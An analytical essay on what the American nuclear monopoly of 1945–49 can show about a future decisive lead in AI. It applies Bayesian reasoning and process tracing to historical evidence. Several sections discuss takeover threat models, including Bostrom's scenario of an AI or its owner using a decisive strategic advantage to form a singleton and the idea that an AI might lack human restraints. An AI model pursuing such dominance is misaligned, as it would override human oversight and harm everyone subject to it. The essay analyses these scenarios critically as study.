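# What the American nuclear monopoly can and cannot show about AI dominance

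## The American nuclear monopoly and the lessons drawn from it

For a little over four years, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. This monopoly began with the first nuclear test, on 16 July 1945, and ended with the first Soviet test, on 29 August 1949. The United States used two bombs in war during that time, on the Japanese cities of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. It never attacked the Soviet Union, its wartime ally and soon its main rival, or issued an ultimatum that Moscow give up its own bomb project or face destruction.

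The episode has since become a stock example in arguments about artificial intelligence. Some researchers think a single company, state or AI system could get far enough ahead to dictate terms to the rest of the world. Nobody has yet held such a lead in AI, so people look for the closest historical precedent, and many choose the American monopoly of the 1940s. They draw opposite lessons from it. Some conclude that a new technology can quickly give one country the chance to dominate the world, and others that a country with that chance can let it pass.

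Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* counts the monopoly from the Trinity test at Alamogordo, New Mexico, on 16 July 1945, three weeks before Hiroshima. The Soviet Union ended it by testing a bomb in Kazakhstan, nicknamed First Lightning in Russian and Joe 1 (after Stalin) by Americans. According to Carnegie Council (2010), the bomb had roughly the same yield as the one dropped on Nagasaki. President Harry Truman told the American public about the test on 23 September 1949, in a statement that is the subject of EBSCO's *Atomic Explosion in the USSR*. Between the two tests, the United States helped to rebuild Japan and Western Europe, and in 1946 it proposed international control of atomic energy (the Baruch Plan) on terms that Stalin refused.

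### Four terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow complete world domination. A *singleton* is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, which could be a world democracy, a tyranny, a dominant AI or a set of global norms with the power to enforce itself. Bostrom had warned in an earlier essay, *What is a Singleton?*, that some ways of creating one carry serious harms and risks. His example was one nation trying to do it by force while its opponents still have significant power, which fairly describes what an American attempt in 1947 would have looked like.

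*Exploitation* here means using an advantage, by force or threat, to make one's dominance over rivals last. Bombing Hiroshima to end a war was not exploitation in this sense, but using the bomb to stop the Soviet Union from ever building its own would have been.

A *preventive war* is one that a state starts to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, when the rival is not about to attack. A pre-emptive war answers an attack that seems imminent. Writers on AI often use one term for the other. All the proposals of the late 1940s to strike before the Soviet Union had the bomb were for preventive war, whatever they are called, because there could be no Soviet nuclear attack to pre-empt until the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons.

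### What writers on AI make of the episode

Bostrom's use of the case is more cautious than the versions in circulation. He calls the monopoly only "vaguely analogous" and writes that during it, and for some time afterward, the United States perhaps held a decisive military lead or was "in a position to achieve" one. This leaves open whether the United States already had the advantage in, say, 1946 or would first have had to build it.

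Bostrom describes two ways the United States could in theory have used the bomb to create a singleton. In the harsh version, it builds up its arsenal as fast as it can, then threatens to destroy the industry behind any foreign nuclear programme and carries out the threat if necessary. Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann were among those who favoured something like this. In the milder version, it gives up the bomb in exchange for a strong world government with no vetoes and its own nuclear monopoly. Bostrom thinks the negotiated route might have required fairly little sacrifice. He calls the moral, economic, political and human harm of conquest by nuclear war almost unthinkably large, even against an enemy without nuclear weapons.

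Bostrom accepts that the United States showed restraint, but gives two reasons why a future power with superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) might not. One is that a first strike might do much less harm. If a nation's lead were so great that it could disarm all the others at the press of a button, with nobody hurt and almost nothing broken, striking would be far more tempting. The other is that an AI might lack several of the things that restrain human organisations. He concludes that such a power, with a large enough lead, would be more likely to form a singleton than the United States was.

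Bostrom also uses the monopoly as evidence of how long technological leads last. He lists six technologies that the superpowers raced to develop, with the gap between the first country to succeed and the second. The gap was 49 months for the fission bomb. The others ranged from one month, for putting a person in space, to 60 months, for missiles that carry several independently aimed warheads. The bomb's gap is therefore towards the long end of a small sample. But Bostrom argues that an AI lead could be much shorter and still decisive. In his example, an AI project takes nine months to get from human-level ability to the point where the system contributes more to its own improvement than people do, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month head start reaches superintelligence in month twelve, while its rival does not reach even the self-improvement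 point until month fifteen. The numbers are invented for illustration, and the result depends on the rapid progress in the last three months, which has no counterpart in the bomb's history.

Much of the hedging disappears in retellings. Ben Walker summarised Bostrom's chapter for managers in *Superintelligent takeover*, published in Dialogue Review. He wrote that "quintessentially human considerations" kept the United States from exploiting its advantage and that a similarly dominant AI might face few such barriers. This blunt version of the risk-side lesson assumes that the United States had an advantage it could exploit.

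The alignment researcher Paul Christiano was more tentative in a 2018 online exchange. He thought the United States probably had a decisive advantage, enough, for example, to have stopped the Soviet Union from developing nuclear weapons, and that it did not exploit it. He guessed that a four-year lead in nuclear weapons was decisive but that a two-year lead would not have been. He asked to hear from people who knew the history better, and several commenters replied that the United States had had too few bombs and that its bombers had been too slow.

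Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on decision theory and AI, replied to Christiano with a guess that the United States held back because killing millions of people would have been politically unacceptable in a situation that nobody could regard as self-defence. He also suggested that holding back may have been a mistake by the Americans' own standards, a possibility that the pessimists and the optimists both usually overlook. If a first strike, or the threat of one, would have served what they really valued or lowered the long-run risk of catastrophe, then moral confusion did them great harm. Dai did not endorse the strike, but his suggestion is a useful corrective to the habit of assuming that the absence of a war shows good judgement.

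Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gives the most careful version of the optimistic reading. He appeared on the 80,000 Hours podcast with Nikita Lalwani, a former White House director for technology and national security. Most of their conversation concerns a different obstacle to AI dominance, the ability of nuclear-armed states to retaliate after an attack. The host, Luisa Rodriguez, asked whether AI that removed this obstacle, by locating every one of a rival's nuclear weapons, would let its owner impose its will. Winter-Levy answered that the United States once had nuclear weapons when the Soviet Union did not, and did not act on the advantage. He said American leaders thought the public would not tolerate a first strike, did not want another war, and did not want the world to see them as the aggressor. More generally, he said, ethical, political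 and international norms often keep states from using all the power they have.

Only Winter-Levy makes that argument. Lalwani raised a similar doubt without appealing to the 1940s. She asked whether a president would believe an AI system's report of where all of China's weapons were, and believe it firmly enough to stake the country on an attack that no one can rehearse. Her point is about uncertainty, so it would apply even to a leader with no scruples. Winter-Levy used his precedent to say only that such considerations *might* continue to constrain states.

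Elon Musk gives the most flattering version of the case. The Post Millennial's *Elon Musk says 'We are sleepwalking our way into World War III'* reports an online discussion, mostly about the war in Ukraine, in which he said that the United States could have subjugated anyone after the Second World War but instead helped to rebuild Japan and Europe, which he called quite unusual by historical standards. The reported remarks mention neither the bomb nor AI. *The Most Powerful Thing America Ever Did Wasn’t Building the Bomb* (Huffman, 2026) gives a second-hand version that does mention the bomb. In it, Musk says "we got nukes, nobody else got nukes", and that the country would not even have had to lose soldiers. In the words quoted, he is praising America and makes no forecast about AI. Anyone who cites him for the view that the winner of an AI race will be benevolent is adding an inference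 that these remarks don't contain.

The addition is hard to reconcile with the first half. Musk admires American conduct because he thinks it was rare. If he is right that most powers in that position would have behaved worse, the next one probably will, unless there is reason to think it resembles the United States of 1945.

### The two arguments, premise by premise

None of these people sets out a full argument from the monopoly to AI. Assembled from Bostrom's chapter and its retellings, the risk argument goes roughly like this:

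1. Between 1945 and 1949, a lead of about four years in one technology gave the United States the ability to dominate the world.
2. Advanced AI could give whoever leads in it at least as great an advantage over rivals.
3. The United States left its advantage unused because of the costs of nuclear war and because of the caution and scruples of the people in charge.
4. Those costs and scruples would weigh much less on the holder of a decisive AI lead, especially if the holder is itself an AI system.
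5. An actor that is able to dominate its rivals, and has little holding it back, usually does so.
6. Therefore whoever gains a decisive lead in AI will probably use it to dominate.

The optimistic argument, put together from Winter-Levy's remarks and the use that others might make of Musk's, is shorter:

1. Between 1945 and 1949 the United States had the ability to dominate the world.
2. It did not use that ability.
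3. It held back because of its norms, its politics or its character.
4. Similar norms, politics or character would hold back whoever gains a decisive lead in AI.
5. Therefore whoever gains such a lead will probably not use it to dominate.

Bostrom's pessimistic argument and Walker's optimistic one both assume that the United States could have dominated the world. If it could not have, Bostrom loses his precedent for a decisive lead, and Walker loses the example of restraint, since a country shows restraint only by not doing something it could have done. Bostrom would lose less, because his case about AI rests mainly on what would be possible with an advantage that was much larger and easier to use.

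Bostrom and Winter-Levy also give largely the same reasons why the United States did not use its monopoly to dominate other countries. Bostrom lists moral and political drawbacks, while Winter-Levy cites public opinion and fear of looking like the aggressor. They disagree about whether these reasons carry over to AI, which depends on what people objected to. A public opposed only to killing millions of Russians might accept a bloodless victory, but one opposed to ruling other nations at all would still object. The events of 1945 to 1949 are consistent with either kind of public, because no bloodless option was available.

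The American nuclear monopoly cannot support the risk argument's premise that an able and unrestrained actor usually goes ahead, because the 1940s offer no example of one doing so. Evidence for that premise has to come from theory or other cases.

### Ability and willingness

Both arguments conflate two questions: whether a large lead gives its holder the ability to dominate, and whether holders who have that ability use it.

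Whether a country is able to dominate others depends largely on what domination requires. *Decisive strategic advantage*, a short topic page on the EA Forum, notes that it may require much more than the ability to threaten destruction, because the dominant power might also have to be safe from every present and future attack. A country that can burn several cities may still be unable to govern a continent or keep hidden laboratories closed for decades. Winter-Levy made a related point using Vietnam and the Taliban, both of which outlasted the United States despite its overwhelming technological lead.

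The confusion between ability and willingness was already visible in 2014, the year Bostrom's book came out. *Superintelligence 7* (Grace 2014) opened an online reading group's discussion of the chapter, in which one participant suggested that the United States could have bombed Soviet cities with its first few weapons, built more while the enemy was off balance, and gone on to dominate the world. Another replied that the Soviet Union had survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to the Germans in 1941 and 1942, and would probably have responded to the loss of a few cities by overrunning the rest of Europe. A third thought Bostrom's point about risk aversion answered much of this objection, because the United States would probably have declined even odds of supremacy or ruin, whereas an AI without that aversion might accept them. But the objection was about ability, and this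 answer was about willingness. Grace added a complication that applies to both, which is that the United States was a large fraction of the world, and any small group inside it would have struggled to do alone what the whole nation might have done.

*Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* combines the questions of ability and will, which Bostrom keeps separate. Pimpale's definition gives an actor a decisive strategic advantage only if it has both the unilateral ability and the "plausible political will" to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing with its own. He argues that a weapon an actor would never use, even in retaliation, can hardly count as decisive. This definition makes sense for listing threats, but it works poorly for studying the 1940s. If the United States lacked the will to strike, then by definition it had no decisive advantage, and we could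 not ask why it failed to use one.

Each question should have its own number. Let *q*, the ability, be the probability that the United States could have turned its monopoly into lasting dominance. Let *p*, the propensity, be the probability that an actor able to dominate its rivals does so. An observer in July 1945 could have estimated the chance of successful American domination by multiplying the two. Someone who put both at one half would have arrived at one in four. So would someone who thought that the bomb made domination certainly possible (*q* = 1) but that only one able power in four would go through with it (*p* = 0.25). These two observers would have been equally unsurprised by what happened, but they would disagree sharply about how likely the next actor able to dominate is to do so.

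## How much a single observation can change a belief

We learn most about *p*, the propensity to dominate, if the United States could have turned its 1940s monopoly into lasting dominance (*q* = 1) and clearly chose not to. People dispute both claims, and doubt about either weakens the evidence. If we assume both for now, we can find the largest change in belief about *p* that the episode could justify.

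### Bayes's rule and one case of restraint

Bayes's rule is the standard rule in probability theory for revising a belief when new evidence comes in. It is easiest to use with odds. Take the odds between two hypotheses before the evidence (the prior odds) and multiply them by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. The result is the odds after the evidence (the posterior odds):

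posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose that an actor able to dominate its rivals does so with probability 0.8 under hypothesis A and 0.2 under hypothesis B. Someone who finds A and B equally believable starts with odds of 1 to 1 and gives the next able actor a 50% chance of dominating its rivals, the average of 0.8 and 0.2. Then one able actor holds back. The probability of that was 0.8 under B and 0.2 under A, so the likelihood ratio is 4 in favour of B. The odds are now 4 to 1 for B, which makes B 80% probable. The chance that the next able actor dominates its rivals falls to 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, or 32%.

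A fall from 50% to 32% is a large change from one event. But it still leaves almost one chance in three that the next actor able to dominate will do so, which is too high a risk to justify relaxing.

The statistician I. J. Good measured the weight of evidence in decibels, as ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Fairfield and Charman recommend his scale to political scientists in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing* (2017). A ratio of 4 is 6 decibels. They discuss another scholar's example with this ratio and call it "salient, but not decisive enough" to settle a question. For decisive evidence they suggest about 30 decibels, a ratio of 1,000. Reaching that threshold would take five independent cases of restraint, each as informative as this one.

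The size of the change also depends on the prior belief. A pessimist who was 90% sure of A before the monopoly expected able actors to exploit their advantage 74% of the time. After one case of restraint, the pessimist is still 69% sure of A and expects exploitation 62% of the time. For an optimist who was 90% sure of B, the expected rate of exploitation falls from 26% to 22%. The two saw the same event and agree on the likelihood ratio, but their expectations are still 40 percentage points apart. For this reason, Fairfield and Charman suggest that researchers can report likelihood ratios and let readers supply their own priors. When the evidence is weak, readers may agree only on the direction in which to revise their beliefs.

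Even the likelihood ratio is partly a matter of choice, because it depends on which hypotheses one compares. Nobody has a good reason to think that the true propensity is one of the two values chosen. If the propensity had been 0.6 under A and 0.4 under B, the same case of restraint would have given a ratio of 1.5 and lowered the forecast from 50% to 48%. With 0.99 and 0.01, the ratio would have been 99 and the forecast would have dropped to 2%.

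### Spreading belief over every possible propensity

Pierre-Simon Laplace avoided this problem by treating every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely at the start. His *rule of succession* follows from that assumption. If *s* of *n* able actors have exploited their advantage, the probability that the next one will is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). With one actor and no exploitation, this is 1/3, close to the 32% in the example with two hypotheses.

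Laplace's starting point is Beta(1, 1), one of a family of priors that statisticians write as Beta(*a*, *b*). Someone with such a prior forecasts as if they had already seen *a* cases of exploitation and *b* cases of restraint, so one new case of restraint lowers their probability of exploitation in the next case from *a*/(*a* + *b*) to *a*/(*a* + *b* + 1). The Jeffreys prior, which the British scientist Harold Jeffreys proposed as another way of expressing ignorance, is Beta(½, ½), and it gives 1/4 after one case of restraint. A Beta(10, 10) prior, held by someone already fairly confident that the propensity is near one half, gives 10/21.

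| Starting belief about *p* | Forecast before | Forecast after one case of restraint | Chance, after it, that *p* is above one half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either 0.8 or 0.2, equally likely | 50% | 32% | 20% |
| Laplace, Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 33% | 25% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(½, ½) | 50% | 25% | 18% |
| Beta(10, 10) | 50% | 48% | 41% |

All four priors start from 50%, so the differences come from what each assumes about how alike able actors are. The Jeffreys prior gives extra weight to values of *p* near 0 and near 1, where nearly all able actors behave the same way. If they do, observing one is very informative about the others. Beta(10, 10) puts most of its weight on values near 0.5, where able actors behave more like tosses of a roughly fair coin, so observing one reveals little about the others.

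A pessimist can use the same method. Someone with a Beta(8, 2) prior, who expects exploitation 80% of the time, comes down to 73%.

The forecasts also don't show how much uncertainty remains. After one case of restraint, someone who began with Laplace's prior should be 90% confident only that the propensity lies between about 3% and 78%. That range includes worlds in which exploitation is very rare and worlds in which it usually happens.

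### Four years of decisions by one government

An optimist might object that the United States held back more than once. The monopoly lasted four years, and the government could have chosen war in each of them. If we count one decision a year and treat the four as independent, the likelihood ratio is 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256, and the probability of hypothesis B rises to 99.6%.

The decisions were nothing like independent, though. Truman was president throughout, and whatever kept him from attacking in one year, whether conscience or a shortage of bombs, was probably still there the next. Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several members of one household. They calculate an *effective sample size*, the number of independent observations that would carry as much information as the related ones they have:

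effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of observations and *ρ* is the correlation between any two of them, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they always agree. Four decisions with a correlation of 0.8 count as 4/3.4, or about 1.2 independent ones. Even if a government decided every day for four years not to attack, those decisions would count as no more than 1.25 independent ones at the same correlation.

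Bayes's rule gives much the same result. Fairfield and Charman stress that one must judge each new piece of evidence in light of the evidence already counted. If the correlation between decisions is 0.8, a government that has held back once will hold back again with probability 0.84 under A and 0.96 under B. The second decision therefore has a likelihood ratio of only 1.14, or 0.6 decibels. I. J. Good thought one decibel was about the smallest difference in belief that people can reliably judge.

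The 0.8 is a guess. At a correlation of 0.3, the four decisions would count as 2.1 independent ones. Anyone arguing for the lower correlation has to show that the reasons for holding back changed from one decision to the next, and listing more occasions on which no war happened does not show that.

### The case for learning from one case

Social scientists have long disagreed about whether we can learn anything general from a single case, and the psychologist Donald Campbell argued both sides. In 1966 he and Julian Stanley wrote that studies of one group, observed only once, were "of almost no scientific value". In 1975 he described his own "extreme oscillation away from my earlier dogmatic disparagement of case studies". Flyvbjerg (2006) quotes both passages in *Five Misunderstandings About Case-Study Research*. By 1975 Campbell reasoned that ordinary, qualitative observation is noisy and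 biased but that we have no other route to knowledge. This is a good reason to study the 1940s closely, but it doesn't help us estimate how often actors who can exploit an advantage do so.

Flyvbjerg's stronger argument is that some cases are far more informative than others. After the invention of the air pump, a single demonstration in a vacuum could show that a feather and a piece of lead fall at the same speed. Because these materials are so different, one could expect the result to hold for nearly everything else. Flyvbjerg also cites a 1960s study in which the sociologist John Goldthorpe and his colleagues tested the idea that well-paid workers were losing their class identity. They chose Luton, a prosperous English industrial town where the idea was most likely to hold, and found a separate working-class culture. If the idea failed in Luton, it would probably fail in less favourable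 places too.

The vacuum experiment works so well partly because one piece of lead behaves like any other. Someone certain that *p* is either exactly 0 or exactly 1 would likewise need to observe only one able actor to find out which. Governments vary more than lead does, so Luton is the better model for the nuclear monopoly.

Harry Eckstein, a political scientist, introduced the term *crucial case* for an especially strong test of a theory. A theory loses a lot of credibility if it fails where it should easily have succeeded, and gains a lot if it succeeds where it was likely to fail. An optimist could argue that the monopoly was a crucial case for the theory that able actors exploit their advantages, because the United States had a weapon nobody else had and a hostile rival that was working to catch up. If the United States held back under those conditions, that would be strong evidence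 against the theory. A pessimist can reply that the case did not favour the theory, because exploiting the monopoly meant killing huge numbers of people just after a world war, with weapons whose effects everyone had seen.

Bayes's rule shows how much that dispute matters. Suppose hypothesis A still puts the average propensity of able actors at 0.8, but its supporters may adjust the figure for the circumstances of the 1940s. If those circumstances raised the probability of exploitation to 0.95, restraint had a probability of only 0.05 under A. If restraint still has a probability of 0.8 under B, the likelihood ratio is 16, and someone who began at even odds becomes 94% sure of B. If the circumstances instead lowered the probability of exploitation to 0.5, the ratio is 1.6 and the same person becomes only 62% sure of B. Calling the case crucial means claiming the higher ratio, and that claim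 needs an argument that does not depend on how things turned out.

### Looking inside the case

So far the only evidence has been the outcome, but records of the monopoly also include minutes, memoirs, war plans and diaries. *Process tracing* means testing explanations of a case against such evidence from within it. Van Evera (1997), in *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science*, classifies these tests by how certain and how unique their predictions are. A prediction is *certain* to the extent that it must come true if the explanation is right, and *unique* to the extent that no other explanation predicts it.

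A *hoop test* checks a prediction that is certain but not unique. Van Evera's example is whether the accused was in the state on the day of the murder. If he wasn't, he is innocent, but being there hardly proves him guilty. The same test applies to the explanation that American leaders had a workable plan for dominating the Soviet Union and rejected it on moral grounds. This explanation fails if the records show that they never believed any such plan would work. If they did believe in one, the explanation remains possible, but so does the rival explanation that they rejected the plan because it would have cost too much.

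A *smoking-gun test* uses a prediction that is unique but not certain. A suspect found standing over the body with a smoking gun is almost surely guilty, but not being found that way doesn't rule out guilt. For the moral explanation, the smoking gun would be a private record showing that a president accepted that a strike would succeed with tolerable consequences but refused because he thought it was wrong. Failing to find such a record would prove little, because presidents do not write down everything they think.

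Van Evera calls a test *doubly decisive* when its prediction is both certain and unique, like a bank's security film that shows the robber's face. Such tests are very rare. Most predictions in history are neither certain nor unique, and he calls tests of these *straws in the wind*.

Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, teaches the four tests with the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which a racehorse disappears from its stable and the guard dog does nothing. The dog's silence suggests that it knew the thief. Collier classes this clue as a straw in the wind, because it points towards a suspect without confirming anything. The absence of an American attack during the nuclear monopoly is a similar clue, because several quite different explanations would account for it.

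These tests partly address the objection that a single case provides only one data point. Van Evera points out that if a theory says that A causes B through two intermediate steps, a researcher can test six links, including the indirect ones, and each may yield several predictions. Researchers could therefore check a dozen predictions of one explanation of American restraint against the archives, even though there was only one monopoly.

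Fairfield and Charman use likelihood ratios instead of named tests for the same purpose. The researcher writes down specific rival explanations, imagines each in turn to be true, and asks how surprising each piece of evidence would then be. They treat testimony as the fact that a particular person said something, and leave open whether it was true. This matters a great deal for the 1940s. If a former official wrote that conscience had restrained America, we would expect him to write it if it was true. But because conscience makes a better story, we might also expect him to write it if the real reason was a shortage of bombs.

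Their worked example is a Chilean tax reform of 2005, when the right-wing opposition agreed to abolish a tax subsidy that benefited the rich. Fairfield's explanation was that the president had shamed the opposition by linking the subsidy to inequality during an election campaign. Informants from the governing coalition said it had considered abolishing the subsidy several times before but had given up each time because the right resisted. Fairfield and Charman judged that these reports strongly favoured her explanation, by 30 decibels, over the theory that Chile's political institutions encourage consensus, since the institutions had been the same each time. The reports favoured her explanation only slightly, by 3 decibels, over the theory that the right's wealthy supporters no longer had much money at stake.

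They acknowledge the drawbacks. Archival evidence doesn't determine the numbers, so using them may make vague judgements look more precise than they are. The analysis is also long. Their appendix on this one reform is longer than Fairfield's original article, which covered three other cases as well.

### One outcome and many possible causes

The main objection to learning from the monopoly is that its outcome fits too many explanations. Suppose that, before knowing the outcome, we think it equally likely that American leaders had scruples about dominating the Soviet Union, feared the consequences of a war, or lacked the means. If the probability of no domination is 0.9 under each of the first two explanations and 1 under the third, then learning that there was no domination moves their probabilities from 33% each to 32%, 32% and 36%. We learn almost nothing from the outcome alone about why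 it happened, and it slightly favours the lack of means, which involves no restraint.

Political scientists have had the same difficulty with the decades after the monopoly. Nina Tannenwald argues that horror at the bombing of Japan grew into a "nuclear taboo", a norm that kept later American leaders from using the bomb in other crises. The two main rival explanations that Fairfield and Charman list are that other countries' weapons deterred the United States and that nuclear weapons had little military use. Non-use alone cannot show which of the three explanations is right. Collier writes that Tannenwald first had to use official documents, memoirs and other sources to establish that the horrified reaction happened, how widespread it was, and whether it amounted to a taboo.

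Causes can also work together, which makes Bayes's rule awkward to apply because it works best when only one hypothesis can be true. Fairfield and Charman address this by dividing the possibilities more finely. For the monopoly, one might compare "mainly scruples", "mainly cost" and "both in roughly equal measure". These hypotheses allow for combined causes, but they are so similar that few documents could help distinguish them.

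Process tracing can reduce the confusion, but only by drawing on knowledge from outside the case. Mahoney, in an article on the logic of its tests, describes the method as combining observations from one case with existing generalisations. For example, to read a president's silence about preventive war as a sign of scruples, we need some idea, drawn from other presidents, of how often presidents stay silent for other reasons.

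Even a perfect explanation of why the American government held back would not establish *p*. To use that explanation in a forecast, we would still need to know how common the cause is among actors able to dominate. If the cause was public horror at mass killing, the forecast depends on how many of those actors answer to a public and would have to kill on that scale to dominate.

### "Always" and "usually"

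One clear case of restraint would still disprove the claim that every actor able to dominate its rivals does so. If the claim is true, restraint has zero probability, so by Bayes's rule, observing it reduces the claim's probability to zero, however confident its supporters were. Flyvbjerg emphasizes this power of single cases to refute. Sarmiento, Whelan and Sprenger (2018), in *Case Studies and Popperian Falsification*, agree with him but add that it works only against claims that something happens in every case.

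Few claims about power meet that condition. Van Evera observes that nearly all laws in social science are probabilistic. The risk argument requires only that domination usually follows, and Bostrom claims only that it is more likely. We should expect occasional exceptions to such claims. If the United States had the ability to dominate, the monopoly shows that domination is not inevitable, but Bostrom does not claim that it is.

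Supporters of a universal claim can also answer a counterexample by adding a condition. Van Evera considers this legitimate as long as everyone recognizes that the theory is now narrower. For example, "every able actor exploits its advantage" could become "every able actor exploits its advantage when it would lose little by doing so". The 1940s would then count neither for nor against the claim, because the United States would have lost a great deal by exploiting its advantage.

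The optimist's conclusion is also a claim about frequency, because it includes the word "probably". Showing that restraint is usual requires a run of cases, or a strong prior from elsewhere, because one case shows only that restraint is possible. Under Laplace's rule, the chance of exploitation in the next case would fall to 10% only after eight independent cases of restraint with no exceptions.

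## Whether the advantage was in fact left unexploited

Anyone who applies Bayes's rule to the monopoly must first decide whether it was restraint or exploitation. With Laplace's prior, the probability that the next actor able to exploit such an advantage will do so falls to 1/3 if the monopoly counts as restraint and rises to 2/3 if it counts as exploitation. The American government used the bomb in war and in diplomacy during those four years, and some of those uses look like exploitation if the word covers more than conquest. Most people who cite the episode call it restraint, because the United States neither conquered nor disarmed the Soviet Union.

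If a government tries to dominate a rival and fails, that is evidence that it lacked the ability, but also that it was willing.

### Hiroshima and Nagasaki

In August 1945 Truman said he aimed to end the war with Japan quickly and save American lives. After Hiroshima he threatened to go on using the bomb "until we have completely destroyed Japan's capacity to make war". *New Evidence on Truman's Decision* (Messer, 1995) puts the dead in Hiroshima and Nagasaki at nearly 200,000. Japan surrendered within days of the second bomb.

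Historians still disagree about how much the bombs contributed to Japan's surrender. Less than a year after the war, the official US Strategic Bombing Survey concluded that Japan would in all probability have surrendered before November 1945, when the American invasion was due to begin, even without the bombs or the Soviet declaration of war. The historian Alex Wellerstein told Stars and Stripes that it is not clear whether the bombs alone ended the war.

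The United States exploited its monopoly in the everyday sense when it destroyed two Japanese cities with a weapon nobody could use against it in return. But the bombings are a poor example of a country using a new lead to make itself dominant. Japan was already losing a war that had begun before anyone had the bomb, and the United States would have occupied and disarmed it even if it had won by other means.

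Americans had no general objection to dropping atomic bombs on cities, so such an objection cannot explain why the United States did not bomb Moscow. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, wrote afterwards that between 1941 and 1945 he never heard the president or any other responsible official suggest that atomic energy should not be used in war, and that the common objective had been to be the first to build the weapon, and to use it. In polls that Messer cites from just after the war, 54% of Americans approved of using the two bombs as Truman had, and only 5% thought he should have used none. Another 23% were disappointed that the United States had not dropped more before Japan could surrender. But these officials and members of the public were thinking of an enemy in a long war, and might have felt differently about an unprovoked attack on a recent ally.

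### Atomic diplomacy

Within weeks of the end of the war, *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, was accusing the Truman administration of "atomic diplomacy", meaning that it was trying to intimidate the Soviet Union with its nuclear monopoly.

American officials expected the bomb to help them with Moscow. *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005) collects many of the documents. According to his diary, Stimson said in May 1945 that the United States held a "royal straight flush", because the Soviets needed American help and industry and the United States would soon have a unique weapon. The next day he thought of the bomb as the "master card" in American diplomacy. Even so, he credited part of America's leverage to its economy.

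The historian Gar Alperovitz went much further in *Atomic Diplomacy* (1965), arguing that Truman put off a confrontation with Stalin, and delayed the Potsdam summit, until scientists had tested the bomb. In his view, Truman then used the bomb mainly to impress the Soviets, and the monopoly gave American leaders the confidence for a "diplomatic offensive" after Hiroshima. One piece of evidence is the diary of Joseph Davies, a former ambassador to Moscow, who wrote on 21 May 1945 that Truman wanted to delay the talks until July, when the test would be over.

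J. Samuel Walker's *The Decision to Use the Bomb* traces the reaction to Alperovitz's book. Robert Maddox checked its footnotes and called it "creative writing". Martin Sherwin found no evidence of a planned showdown. He and Barton Bernstein concluded that the main purpose of the bombing was to end the war, and Bernstein called any diplomatic gain "a bonus". Thomas Hammond also rejected Alperovitz's findings, and found it "almost incredible" that the United States had not taken fuller advantage of its monopoly in 1945.

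Truman's private papers, which surfaced around 1980, contain evidence for both sides. On 17 July 1945 he wrote in his diary that Stalin would enter the war by 15 August, and added "Fini Japs when that comes about." Messer considers this devastating to the claim that only the bomb could have prevented an invasion. The next day, Truman wrote that Japan would give up *before* the Soviets came in, once the bomb appeared over its homeland, and told his wife in a letter that the war would now end a year sooner. J. Samuel Walker finds the papers inconclusive and sometimes contradictory. That seems fair, since Truman was writing privately in a week when his information kept changing.

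Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko offer a compromise in *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War* (2008), which draws on Soviet as well as American archives. According to Bischof's review of the book, *The Nuclear Age* (2010), they think that no president could have failed to use the first bomb to hasten Japan's surrender, but that the second was meant to end the war before the Soviets could invade Manchuria and demand a share in the occupation of Japan. But Truman approved both bombings during the same trip to Potsdam, and the military dropped the second bomb without waiting for a reply to the first, so the two purposes are hard to separate.

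American conduct after Japan's surrender matters more for deciding whether the United States exploited its monopoly, and historians disagree less about it. Bernstein agreed with Alperovitz that the administration made the bomb part of its diplomacy. Lisle Rose, who denied that Truman had bombed Hiroshima for political reasons, still condemned him for later trying to use the monopoly to win concessions from the Soviets. According to J. Samuel Walker, Truman and his secretary of state, James Byrnes, imagined that the bomb would save China, make the Russians easier to deal with in Europe and let American leaders dictate the terms of peace.

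American leaders gained very little from atomic pressure. Bischof reports that at the foreign ministers' conference in London in September 1945, the Soviet minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, ignored Byrnes's "atomic pressure" and pressed Soviet aims in Eastern Europe and North Africa. A second review, Times Higher Education's *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War* (2009), gives Craig and Radchenko's view that Hiroshima hardened Stalin's policy in the short term. The London conference counts against the idea that American leaders were too scrupulous to try nuclear pressure, but finding out whether such pressure generally fails would take statistical studies of many crises.

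### The Baruch Plan

In the next episode, the United States offered to give up the bomb, which looks like the opposite of exploitation. Bernard Baruch, a financier Truman had appointed for the purpose, presented the American plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) contains the full speech. An international authority would own or manage all atomic activity that could threaten world security, from uranium mining onwards. It would license and inspect all other atomic activity, and only it could do research on atomic explosives. Countries that broke the rules would face punishment. Once this system was working, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its knowledge of how to make them.

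The UN Charter allowed punishment only if all five great powers agreed, so any of them could have protected itself with a veto. Baruch insisted on removing the veto in atomic matters. He warned that a country that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, which left little time for debate. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), automatic punishment went much further than the recommendations in Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal's State Department report, on which the plan was based. Time reported that some delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic".

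The Soviet Union wanted the steps in a different order. Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed an agreement that would "ban production and utilization of atomic weapons," as the American ambassador, Smith, put it in a telegram, and require the destruction of existing ones. In October Molotov condemned the Baruch Plan as a way to keep the American monopoly. According to Dialogue Review, Stalin also refused because the United States and its allies could easily have outvoted him once the veto was gone.

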